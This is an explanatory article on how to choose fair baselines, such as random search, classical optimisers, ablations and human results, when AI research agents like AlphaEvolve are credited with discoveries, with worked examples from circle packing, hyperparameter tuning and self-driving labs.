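# Choosing fair baselines when an AI agent is said to have made a research discovery

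## What does a baseline have to show when an agent claims a discovery?

An AI research agent is a system built on an AI model that proposes, runs and revises experiments or programs with little human direction. In the past few years, such agents have found faster algorithms, tighter mathematical bounds and better ways to train other AI models. One of the best known, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, uses large language models to rewrite computer programs repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the system had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years.

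A discovered algorithm works no matter who or what found it. How much the agent contributed is a separate question, because something else might have found the algorithm too, such as random guessing, an old optimisation package, the same language model with a simpler program around it, or a few mathematicians with a month to work on it. To investigate this, researchers run an alternative method, called a baseline, on the same problem and compare its result with the agent's. The baseline estimates what people would have found if something else had replaced the agent or one of its parts.

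### The parts of a search

Circle packing has become a standard test for these systems, and it is simple enough to show every part of one. The task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. If circle i has its centre at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the task is to maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆ while keeping

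- every circle inside the square: rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ
- every pair of circles apart: (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)²

A solution for 26 circles is a list of 78 numbers. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper limit of √(n/π) on the sum of the radii of n circles from the fact that the circles cannot cover more area than the square has. For 26 circles, the limit is about 2.877. The best known packing reaches about 2.636, but nobody has proved that it is optimal.

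The search space is the set of candidate solutions that a method can propose. In this circle-packing problem, a method could propose the 78 numbers directly, a program that computes them by a fixed construction, or a program that searches for them. Novikov and colleagues leave this choice to the user of AlphaEvolve. They suspect that fixed constructions suit problems with very symmetric solutions and that custom search programs suit the rest. Sometimes a line in the prompt influences the choice. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces a system message for OpenEvolve, an open-source project modelled on AlphaEvolve, that steers the model towards placing each circle explicitly and away from iterative search. The search space also limits how good any answer can be. When Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, capped every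 radius at 0.1, all the methods they tried stopped at a score of 2.514.

The next part is the proposer, which generates candidates. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems it is a language model, and the technique is called code evolution. The scaffold is the program that organises the model's calls, tools and memory. In each round it picks an earlier program from a database, adds a few others for inspiration, prompts the model for an edit, runs the result and stores it with its score.

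The evaluator that computes the score for circle packing is a few lines of code that check 26 circles against the walls and 325 pairs against each other, then add up the radii. Even so, two teams can get different numbers for the same packing. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve's checker allows errors of up to 10⁻⁶, the checker in ShinkaEvolve (another open-source system, from the company Sakana AI) allows 10⁻⁷, and AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap. ShinkaEvolve's headline value for 26 circles is 2.635983283. The current record is lower, at 2.635983084919, as listed in October 2026 on Packomania, a website that tracks the best known packings. ShinkaEvolve's looser tolerance is enough to explain the difference.

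A trial is one candidate proposed and scored. The budget is how much a method may use, measured in trials, money, computation or time. These units are not interchangeable, because a single trial in code evolution can be large. The prompt in *CodeEvolve* (2025) allows each packing program 60 seconds, and Gideoni and colleagues allowed five minutes, so a hundred trials may contain hours of ordinary numerical optimisation. Finally, a person or program chooses which candidate to report, normally the one with the highest score.

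People supply much of this. In Novikov and colleagues' own diagram, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same division in well-known cases from drug discovery and materials science, where researchers specified the problem, provided the data and defined success.

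### Three claims in one announcement

Announcements of a new result tend to run three claims together.

The record claim is that the artefact, here the packing, beats the best one known. Anyone with the packing's 78 numbers and a checker can test this without running a rival method. For 26 circles the old value was 2.634, from a list that gives only three decimals. AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 is higher however that figure was rounded, so the record claim was true, but the record did not last long. According to Zuse Institute Berlin, a team beat some of AlphaEvolve's packings within weeks using Xpress, a commercial optimisation program. FICO, which sells Xpress, reports 2.63591551 for 26 circles. Packomania listed a still higher value on 24 July 2026 and replaced it three days later.

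The method claim is that the agent's way of searching works well for finding such artefacts compared with the alternatives. A single record is weak evidence for this. Testing it requires running other methods on the same problems under the same conditions, preferably several times.

An efficiency claim is that the agent reaches its result with less money, time or computation. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) make this claim in *ShinkaEvolve* for their system, which beat AlphaEvolve's packing within 150 trials, where they say existing approaches typically need thousands. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new Packomania records for $28, but the price alone doesn't show that another method would have needed more. The ten packings have between 101 and 114 circles, and Packomania's log mentions none of those sizes before the packings arrived on 2 September 2026,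 so it is hard to tell how strong the previous values were. By early October, other people's packings held eight of the ten records.

The record claim can be true when the other two are false. AlphaEvolve also improved the packing of 32 circles, from 2.936 to 2.93794. In an earlier paper, *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) gave essentially the constraints above to two unmodified general-purpose solvers. They got 2.93957, and the packing passed AlphaEvolve's published checking code. Their improvement on AlphaEvolve's result, about 0.0016, is roughly as large as AlphaEvolve's improvement on the previous record. They report solving formulations of this type in seconds or minutes, whereas Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of language-model samples. So AlphaEvolve did set a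 record for 32 circles, but its method did worse than a solver on that problem and almost certainly used more computation.

In AlphaEvolve's defence, the solver team worked after it and knew the number to beat. Novikov and colleagues also ran one system on more than 50 mathematical problems, where it matched the best known construction on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. Some of AlphaEvolve's tasks, such as improving a training program for a neural network, have no simple formula to give a solver. These points support a broader claim about the method, which the 32-circle result cannot refute. But that claim still lacks a comparison, because the percentages don't show what another method would have scored on the same problems.

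Gideoni and colleagues think baselines went missing from the field partly because claims about methods were merged with claims about discoveries. The AlphaEvolve paper both introduced a method and presented discoveries, and readers could take the discoveries as proof that the method was good. Gideoni and colleagues' own very simple sampling method, on a $20 budget, reached 2.63590 for packing 26 circles, slightly better than AlphaEvolve. Conversely, a good method may set no record, since the best known answers to many of these problems are probably already optimal.

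### Credit against a stated alternative

Credit puts a number on the method claim. Run the system and a stated alternative under the same conditions, and subtract:

credit = score of the system − score of the alternative

When a lower score is better, the sign flips. "The same conditions" means the same problem, search space, evaluator and budget. A comparison has a matched budget when every method gets the same amount of a stated resource.

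Suppose an agent scores 90 on a problem after 1,000 trials. The table defines the usual types of baseline and gives each an invented score.

| Baseline | What it is | Score | Agent's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Draws candidates from the search space without learning from earlier scores | 70 | +20 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one | 82 | +8 |
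| Classical solver | Takes the problem as formulas and applies general mathematical optimisation, with no language model | 91 | −1 |
| Independent sampling | Asks the same language model for many solutions separately and keeps the best | 87 | +3 |
| Sequential sampling | Asks the same model for batches of solutions, showing it a few from the previous batch | 89 | +1 |
| Ablation | Runs the agent itself without one of its parts, for example without the expert hints in its prompt | 84 | +6 |
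| Human baseline | The result people reach on the same problem with recorded time and resources | 80 | +10 |
| Best known result | The highest published value, whatever it cost | 81 | +9 |

The same result of 90 can be reported as anything from −1 to +20, depending on the baseline. A developer who mentions only random search and the old record would be telling the truth but giving most readers the wrong impression.

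The 6 points in the ablation row come from the hints, so the credit for them goes to whoever wrote the hints. The 9 points over the best known result measure the size of the claimed record, but they can't strictly be counted as credit because nobody matched the conditions.

Comparing rows also shows where the agent's lead comes from. The agent beats random search by 20 points and independent sampling by 3, so the language model and its prompt account for 17 of the 20 points, and the rest of the agent accounts for the other 3.

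The same gain may also matter more at some scores than at others. The 26-circle record has improved by a total of about 0.00012 since AlphaEvolve. Some of that could be polishing, but the last change on Packomania, a gain of less than 0.00001, replaced a symmetric arrangement with one that has no symmetry, so even a tiny gain can come from a different packing.

### Curves, seeds and held-out scores

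A best-so-far curve plots the highest score reached up to each trial, which shows how the search progressed as well as where it ended. Lange and colleagues' curve for 26 circles climbs quickly while the programs pick up basic ways of optimising the radii. It then rises slowly as more elaborate constraint-based methods appear, and levels off while restarts refine the best packings. Long flat stretches are common and expensive. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* estimates that a rule for detecting the plateau would have halved the cost with negligible loss in quality.

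If a chart plots score against budget for the baseline and the agent, the agent's credit is the vertical gap between the curves at a chosen budget, and its claimed saving in budget is the horizontal gap at a chosen score. The curves can cross. For example, independent sampling might score 85 to the invented agent's 80 after 100 trials, but 87 to the agent's 90 after 1,000. The agent's credit would then be −5 at 100 trials and +3 at 1,000, and results at only one budget would not show the reversal.

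Results also depend on luck within the method. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and the same search can end with a different result when run with another seed. Language models add more randomness because they sample their output. The *CodeEvolve* prompt includes an instruction to fix the seeds inside each packing program, which makes the program return the same packing every time but doesn't make the search that wrote it repeatable. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on 26 circles with a prompt that contained little expert advice, and only one run reached the published packing. If the true success rate is one in three, a developer who runs the system three times will see at least one success about 70% of the time, and a reader who hears only about the best run will think the method reliable. A fair comparison uses the average or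 the whole spread of runs for both the method and the baseline. Gideoni and colleagues' main comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, though, because running all three of their methods costs more than $70 a problem.

Circle packing avoids another difficulty because its score is exact. In most machine-learning problems the score is an estimate from a limited set of examples, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will partly select those that happen to suit these examples. Researchers therefore use a validation score to compare candidates during the search, then compute a separate test score on examples the search never used. Packing needs a separate test only if the claim is about the program that finds packings. The natural test is then to run that program on numbers of circles that were not used in the search.

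Gideoni and colleagues measured the gap between validation and test accuracy in a task where agents design scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used the 2024 questions for validation and the 2025 questions for testing. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every automated search method, but by only about 5% for majority vote, a hand-made scaffold that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a drop of about 5%. The rest of the drop for the searched scaffolds seems to come from selecting ones that had been lucky on the validation questions. All of the searched scaffolds did worse than majority vote on the test questions.

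## What would random search have found?

Random search draws each new candidate without using earlier scores. It is the easiest baseline to set up, and any method said to learn from its trials should beat it. Several elaborate methods have barely beaten it, mostly because random search needs surprisingly few trials to find a good candidate.

### How many draws it takes

Suppose a fraction p of the search space counts as good. One random draw misses the good part with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives

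chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random search needs 59 trials to have a 95% chance of finding at least one candidate in the top 5%. Each trial has a 0.95 chance of missing the top 5%, so the chance that all n trials miss is 0.95ⁿ, which falls to 0.05 at n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4. For a small top fraction p, the same 95% chance takes about 3/p trials. The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the search space, so 59 are enough for a thousand candidates or a trillion.

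Real experiments can also fail. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 56% of trials ran out of memory in a random search over the training settings of a small language model. Only 44% of draws produced a score, so the chance that a draw both runs and lands in the top 5% of the candidates that run is 0.44 × 0.05 = 0.022. With p = 0.022, the formula gives 135 trials.

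| Target, among candidates that run | Trials for a 95% chance, no crashes | Trials for a 95% chance, 56% crash |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 | 67 |
| Top 5% | 59 | 135 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 680 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,807 |

The extra trials may add little time. In that experiment, a crash took under 30 seconds and a full trial took five minutes, so 135 trials would take only about 14% longer than 59 trials without crashes. A budget counted in trials would therefore penalize random search much more than one counted in hours.

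### Few settings matter

The formula does not determine p. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) argued that p is often large when people tune hyperparameters. These are settings fixed before a neural network trains, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Bergstra and Bengio fitted a statistical model to their results on eight image-classification data sets and found that only one to four of seven settings had much effect on accuracy. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered varied by data set.

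Random search needs no extra trials for settings that make no difference. As an invented example, suppose there are seven settings, and a fifth of the range is good enough for each one that matters. If only one matters, a random trial succeeds with probability p = 0.2, and 14 trials give a 95% chance of at least one success. If three matter, p is 0.2³ = 0.008 and the same chance takes 373 trials. If all seven matter, it takes more than 230,000.

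Grid search, the standard method at the time, tries every combination of a few chosen values, so it wastes trials on settings that don't matter. If only one of two settings matters, nine trials on a 3 × 3 grid test just three values of it, while nine random trials test nine. On the eight data sets, Bergstra and Bengio found that 8 random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100.

They then widened the search space to include ways of preprocessing the images, many of which hurt performance. Random search now needed 32 trials to beat the grids consistently, but with 64 or more it found better models than it had in the narrow space. Whoever chooses the search space therefore affects how many trials the baseline needs.

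Random search did worse against experts on deep belief networks, an older kind of layered network with up to 32 settings. The experts combined hand-tuning with small grid searches, using 41 trials on average. With 128 trials, random search found a better model on one data set, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. The experts looked at earlier results before choosing each trial and carried experience from one data set to the next. An agent can do the same, which should be most useful where the good region is small and earlier scores help locate it.

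### How random search caught up with neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program chooses how to wire a neural network's layers, which engineers used to do by hand. The early methods fully trained every candidate and used thousands of GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). By 2018, methods such as ENAS and DARTS had cut this to a few GPU-days.

The papers that introduced ENAS and DARTS, two methods for automatically designing neural networks, did compare them with random search, but on tiny budgets. The ENAS comparison used a single random architecture. The DARTS comparison used 8 for a language task and 24 for an image task, each trained in full.

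Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search about the same computation as DARTS. They added early stopping, which trains many random architectures briefly, continues training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeats. The architectures are still chosen at random, and the scores only determine how long each one trains. With early stopping, random search evaluated more than 300 architectures on the language task and more than 700 on the image task. Li and Talwalkar also tried weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of trained weights, so scoring each one takes very little compute.

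| Method | Language task (perplexity, lower is better) | Image task (average test error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search as the DARTS team ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 | 2.76% |

On the language task, DARTS's lead over random search shrank from 3.7 points to 0.7 once random search used early stopping and a comparable budget. On the image task, the lead roughly halved. The weight-sharing result on the language task was partly luck, since a second run with new seeds reached only 56.5. On the image task, six weight-sharing runs averaged 2.92%. So DARTS probably kept a small advantage, much smaller than its lead over the original baseline.

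Yu, Sciuto and colleagues found in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2020) that the leading methods did about as well on average as choosing architectures at random. In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020), Yang, Esperança and Carlucci ran eight methods on five data sets and compared each with the average random architecture from its own search space. Many struggled to beat it by a clear margin. The designers had built these search spaces from components they knew worked, so almost any random architecture was decent, and p in the formula was already large before the search began.

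Researchers responded by making the comparison routine and reducing the compute it takes. Lindauer and Hutter published a checklist of good practice that asks researchers to use the same search space and training code for every method and to include random search. Ying, Klein and colleagues trained about 423,000 architectures and released the scores as *NAS-Bench-101* (2019). Anyone can now use those scores to simulate a random search hundreds of times without training a network.

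Random search does much worse when people haven't narrowed the search space first. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang and colleagues searched for whole learning algorithms built from basic mathematical operations. They found that a good algorithm could be as rare as one in 10¹² candidates even for a trivial task, so by the 3/p rule random search would need about three trillion trials. Their evolutionary search, which mutates the better programs, beat random search, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. This result doesn't carry over directly to code evolution, which searches an even larger space of programs but gets its proposals from a language model trained on a great deal of working code.

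### Best scores and the acceleration factor

Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting a method's "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much computation random search would need to do equally well. Researchers who build self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out, use almost the same measure and call it the acceleration factor.

The measure rests on how the best random score grows. Let F(y) be the fraction of the search space that scores y or less. All n random trials score y or less with probability F(y)ⁿ. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, take the expected best score yₙ to be the one at which this probability is one half:

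F(yₙ)ⁿ = 1/2

The median best score is an easy estimate of what random search would have found, though it is not the same as the average best score. After one trial it is the score of the median candidate, after 10 it is at the 93rd percentile of candidates, and after 100 it is at the 99.3rd. If scores follow a bell curve, 10 trials reach about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, 100 reach about 2.5, and 1,000 reach only 3.2.

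Nobody knows F in advance, but one large random run is enough to estimate the curve. Bergstra and Bengio treated 256 trials as 32 separate searches of 8, which showed how much the results of a search that size can vary.

The acceleration factor is then

AF = random trials needed to reach a score ÷ agent trials needed to reach the same score

If random search needs 40 samples to match the other method's result from 20, the factor is 2. When random search never matches the result, *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* gives only a lower bound on the factor. The formula for yₙ also gives an estimate. If an agent reaches a top-0.1% score in 50 trials, random search typically needs 693, so the factor is about 14.

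Running the random campaign only once makes the ratio very unreliable. When the target is the top 1%, one random campaign in twenty reaches it within about 5 trials, and one in twenty needs about 300 or more. The same agent could look sixty times better against an unlucky campaign than against a lucky one.

The factor also depends on the target score. Adesiji and colleagues list two factors, both measured against a grid search, for a laboratory that used Bayesian optimisation to find tough 3D structures. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best score and 56 when it was the optimiser's own best score.

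Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommended random sampling as the standard baseline for problems with no established benchmark. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed 111 studies of self-driving laboratories and found that only about 40% measured performance against an alternative. The reported acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

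The summary figure of six times faster than random sampling is slightly generous. Only 19 of the 33 listed speed-up factors use random search as the reference, and their median is 5. The others compare against grids, evenly spread designs, human choices or another optimiser. Just two of the 19 come from laboratories that physically ran the random experiments. Thirteen replay existing measurements or models fitted to them, and four use simulations. The factor of 100 comes from a simulated campaign in which 100 guided steps matched 10,000 random samples. Teams whose software barely beat chance had less reason to publish a factor, so the true median is probably lower.

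The advantage also depends on when the campaign stops. Adesiji and colleagues found that the ratio of the guided method's best score to random search's peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable parameter. After that, the guided method stops improving while random search continues to improve.

Nearly all of these factors describe Bayesian optimisation and similar methods, so they are weak evidence about agents built on language models. *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test. A robot mixed dyes to match three target colours, with either Bayesian optimisation or the language model Claude Opus 5 choosing each mixture. Claude needed 10, 23 and 11 trials. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two targets and did not match the third within its 48 trials.

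The ratios are about 2.1, 1.5 and more than 4, but they are not acceleration factors over random search, because nobody ran a full random campaign. Each Bayesian run also began with 12 random mixtures, so on two of the three targets the agent had finished before the Bayesian optimiser made its first informed choice. Testing 48 random mixtures for each target would have taken the robot about four more hours per target.

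### Random draws from what?

The result of random search depends on the distribution it samples from. In circle packing, 78 random numbers almost never make a valid packing. Repeatedly asking a language model for packing programs is also random sampling, but from a distribution in which working programs are common.

One clear example is *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026), in which two agents, built on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. Each experiment combined a pretrained network that turns video into features, a second network that processes those features over time, and a set of training choices. There were 108,000 possible combinations, not counting settings that vary continuously. The score was average precision, which is 1 when the model ranks every collision above every harmless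 clip.

Li compared the agents with two versions of random search. One drew 172 new configurations from the whole search space and trained them. The other drew from the 3,003 experiments the agents had completed after the last software bug was fixed. Li shuffled these experiments 1,000 times and averaged the best score found after each number of draws.

| Best average precision after | 50 trials | 100 trials | 500 trials |
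|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, in the order they worked | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Fresh random configurations | 0.965 | 0.975 | not run |
| Random draws from the agents' pool | 0.988 | 0.990 | 0.994 |

Every configuration in the pool came from an agent or from an automatic sweep around an agent's proposal. Drawing from the pool at random therefore can't show what random search would have found without the agents, even though the last row seems to show random search beating them.

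The comparison is also biased against any agent that improves, because 50 random draws from the pool include some of its latest and best trials, while its first 50 trials do not. An agent that learned nothing would roughly match its own shuffled trials, but one that learned a lot would do worse than them early on. Li ran the fresh baseline because of this problem.

The agents lead fresh random search by 0.020 after 50 trials and 0.010 after 100. This comparison has the opposite bias, in the agents' favor. Their "first 50" trials came after 7,466 earlier runs, while random search had no earlier runs to draw on. Bugs had spoiled many of the agents' earlier runs, but the agents had already settled on V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, as the best source of features.

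V-JEPA 2 was one of six such networks on the list, so ten random draws would have an 84% chance of including it at least once, and ten experiments take under two hours on one GPU. The agents first proposed it after about ten days. If people had put V-JEPA 2 on the list from the beginning, random search would have found the most important choice far sooner. If the agents added it, then even the fresh baseline used their best idea.

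The study has a single author and one main task. On a second collision data set, Li ran 31 random experiments but did not compare them with agents. The scores are also hard to reconcile. The highest score in Li's ranking of the best configurations is 0.9245, well below every figure in the table, and Li does not explain the difference. A cleaner test would start the agents with debugged code and an empty history, give them and random search the same list of networks, and repeat both several times.

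## What would a classical optimiser have found?

Unlike random search, classical optimisers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. People were tuning neural networks, robots and laboratory experiments this way long before language models could help. These programs take little compute to run, so an agent that beats random search may still have added nothing to what a free software package would have found. Some optimisers treat the evaluator as a black box and use only its scores. Others, called solvers, need the whole problem written out as formulas.

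### Bayesian optimisation, TPE and CMA-ES

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each trial is expensive, because it puts a lot of calculation into choosing each one. It runs in a loop:

1. Score a few candidates, drawn at random or spread evenly over the search space.
2. Fit a statistical model, called a surrogate, to all the scores so far. For any untried candidate x, the surrogate gives a predicted score μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
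3. Use both numbers to calculate how promising each untried candidate is.
4. Score the most promising one, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar candidates get similar scores, so its predictions are confident near past trials and vague far from them. A common measure of promise is expected improvement: the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best score so far, counting zero if it fails to. When lower scores are better and the best so far is f*, the formula is

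EI(x) = (f* − μ(x)) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term is large when the predicted score is good, and the second is large when the prediction is uncertain.

In an invented example, scores across a search space average 0.990 with a standard deviation of 0.006, and the first trial scores 0.984. Let ρ be the correlation between that score and an untried candidate's, which is close to 1 for near neighbours and 0 for distant ones. The Gaussian process then predicts that the candidate's score has mean μ = 0.990 − 0.006ρ and standard deviation σ = 0.006√(1 − ρ²).

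| Untried candidate | ρ | Predicted score μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the first trial | 0.9 | 0.9846 | 0.0026 | 0.00077 |
| Some way off | 0.5 | 0.9870 | 0.0052 | 0.00091 |
| Far away | 0 | 0.9900 | 0.0060 | 0.00050 |

The optimiser tries the middle candidate next. Its predicted score is worse than the close neighbour's, but the prediction is less certain, which leaves more room for a big improvement. The prediction for the distant candidate is even less certain, but the predicted score is too poor for the extra uncertainty to compensate.

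Tree-structured Parzen estimators (TPE), which James Bergstra and three co-authors introduced in 2011, model how settings are distributed among better and worse trials, rather than predicting a score from the settings. TPE splits past trials into a good group, say the best fifth, and the rest. Within each group, it places a small bump around each past value and adds the bumps up, which gives a density l(x) for the good group and g(x) for the rest. The next trial is the candidate with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). If learning rates near 0.05 are four times as dense among the good trials as among the others, their ratio is 4. Under TPE's assumptions, this ratio ranks candidates in the same order as expected improvement. TPE also easily handles settings chosen from a list and settings that exist only when another has a certain value.

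CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) searches without modelling the scores. It keeps a bell curve over the search space, described by a mean, a step size and a covariance matrix that sets the curve's shape. In each round it draws a batch of candidates from the curve, ranks them and moves the mean towards the better ones. It also stretches the curve along directions that have produced better candidates, lengthens its steps when successive moves point the same way, and shortens them when the moves cancel out.

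### The autoresearch comparison

Autoresearch, a code repository by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a test case for agents that tune neural networks. A language-model agent edits a script that trains a language model of about 50 million parameters, runs the script for five minutes, checks the score, then edits the best version so far. The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Karpathy's starting script scores about 0.991, and his agent reached about 0.978 in fewer than 100 trials.

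Ferreira and colleagues asked what classical optimisers would have done with the same script. A parser collected every constant that the script defines by name, which gave 14 hyperparameters, including the network's depth, batch sizes, several learning rates and the pattern of attention across layers. The researchers set the range for each one by hand. They then gave nine methods 24 hours of training on one GPU and ran each with three random seeds. The 24 hours did not include the time language models took to produce their proposals.

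The table leaves out a few variants. Each score is the mean of the runs' best scores, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Method | What it could change | Best score | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
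| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code in the script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC (Bayesian optimisation with a random-forest surrogate) | 14 settings | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code in the script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

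TPE improved on the starting script by 0.014, while random search improved on it by 0.004, so most of TPE's gain came from learning from earlier scores. Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of this difference to GPU memory. TPE and CMA-ES learned which regions of the search space crash the GPU, while random search kept sampling from them.

They also conclude that the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 "still falls short of TPE". The gap is 0.0002, but with three runs each and the standard deviations above, its standard error is about 0.0019, so the two methods tied. Reliably detecting a true difference of 0.0002 would take roughly 2,000 runs of each method. The agent's lead of 0.0015 over CMA-ES is also within the noise. Its lead over random search is about five standard errors, which is hard to explain by luck. The tie with TPE still weakens the case for crediting the agent, because an optimiser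 from 2011 did as well by adjusting 14 settings as a leading language model did by rewriting the code.

But the two methods were searching different spaces. The agent's prompt let it change the architecture, the training loop and the optimiser that updates the network's weights, while TPE could change only the 14 settings. The freedom to edit code clearly helped Qwen3.5-27B. It scored 0.9814 with that freedom and 0.9904 without it, which is barely better than where it started. In the restricted version, its consecutive proposals were only about a seventh as far apart as TPE's, so it mostly stayed close to the starting settings. Ferreira and colleagues did not run Opus 4.6 on its own in the restricted space, so we can't separate how well Opus searches from how much it gains by being free to edit code.

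An agent and TPE can reach the same score through different improvements. The agent may have found a better architecture that TPE could have tuned further. Running TPE on the agent's final script would test this, as would starting an agent from TPE's best settings. Ferreira and colleagues suggest pairing CMA-ES with a code-editing agent as future work.

Their hybrid, Centaur, had the best average. CMA-ES proposes a candidate for every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model sees that candidate, along with CMA-ES's mean, step size and covariance matrix and some past results, and may substitute its own, which it nearly always does. CMA-ES then updates on the result, whichever of them proposed the candidate. With Opus 4.6, the hybrid beat TPE by 0.0029, but a t-test on three runs of each gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference could be luck. One run of CMA-ES alone reached 0.9741,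 almost level with the hybrid's average, while another reached only 0.9829.

It is unclear how much the language model adds to the hybrid. In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the model proposed 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its proposals set new bests slightly less often than CMA-ES's did. When Qwen3.5-27B proposed 80% of the trials, the score fell to 0.9902. But replacing Qwen with Opus improved the hybrid by more than three standard errors while CMA-ES stayed the same, which suggests that good proposals matter. An extra baseline in which TPE or small random changes supply the language model's 30% of trials would be easy to run and would settle some of this.

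Both sides of the comparison could be stronger. Ferreira and colleagues left out classical methods that stop poor trials early, although early stopping brought random search close to DARTS in neural architecture search. They also left out methods that carry over results from earlier tuning tasks. The language models had no tools for looking up papers or documentation, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode switched off. The comparison also covers only one task with one small model.

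### Letting the agent use the optimiser

An agent can call a classical optimiser instead of competing with it. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Sara that controls a Bayesian optimisation program. Before each expensive trial, Sara can get predictions or candidates from the program's surrogate model, check how well the model fits, narrow the search ranges or change the rule for choosing candidates. It can also ignore the surrogate's suggestion and try something else.

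The team compared Sara with Ax (a standard Bayesian optimisation package), Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid, and quasi-random points spread evenly over the space, running each method with ten seeds. The score is regret, the gap between the best value found and the best possible one, so lower is better. The table shows median regret for five of the twelve problems, with Claude Opus 4.8 as Sara's language model.

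| Problem | Quasi-random | Ax | Hybrid | Sara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann test function, 6 settings, no description | 1.22 | 0.012 | 0.28 | 0.011 |
| Ackley test function, 10 settings, no description | 19.3 | 4.3 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Neural network tuning (Dionis data), described in words | 12.5 | 3.0 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Simulated Suzuki reaction, described in words | 64.2 | 1.3 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| Simulated Buchwald–Hartwig reaction, described in words | 80.7 | 7.4 | 66.9 | 0.3 |

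When the language model is given no information about the problem, Sara does about as well as Ax, so the agent shows no advantage over a classical optimiser. When the model is given a description in words, Sara does better than Ax, and much better on the simulated reactions. Brunzema and colleagues attribute this to the model's prior knowledge of chemistry, which leads it to start near sensible temperatures and catalyst amounts, while Ax has to find them from scratch, searching temperatures from 0 to 150 °C.

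That makes the comparison with Ax a little unfair, because a chemist who was told the name of the reaction could have narrowed Ax's ranges before the first trial. The missing baseline is Ax with ranges set by a chemist, which would show how much of Sara's lead comes from knowing the field and how much from searching well. The reactions are also formulas the researchers wrote, so textbook knowledge helps only as far as the formulas follow the textbook.

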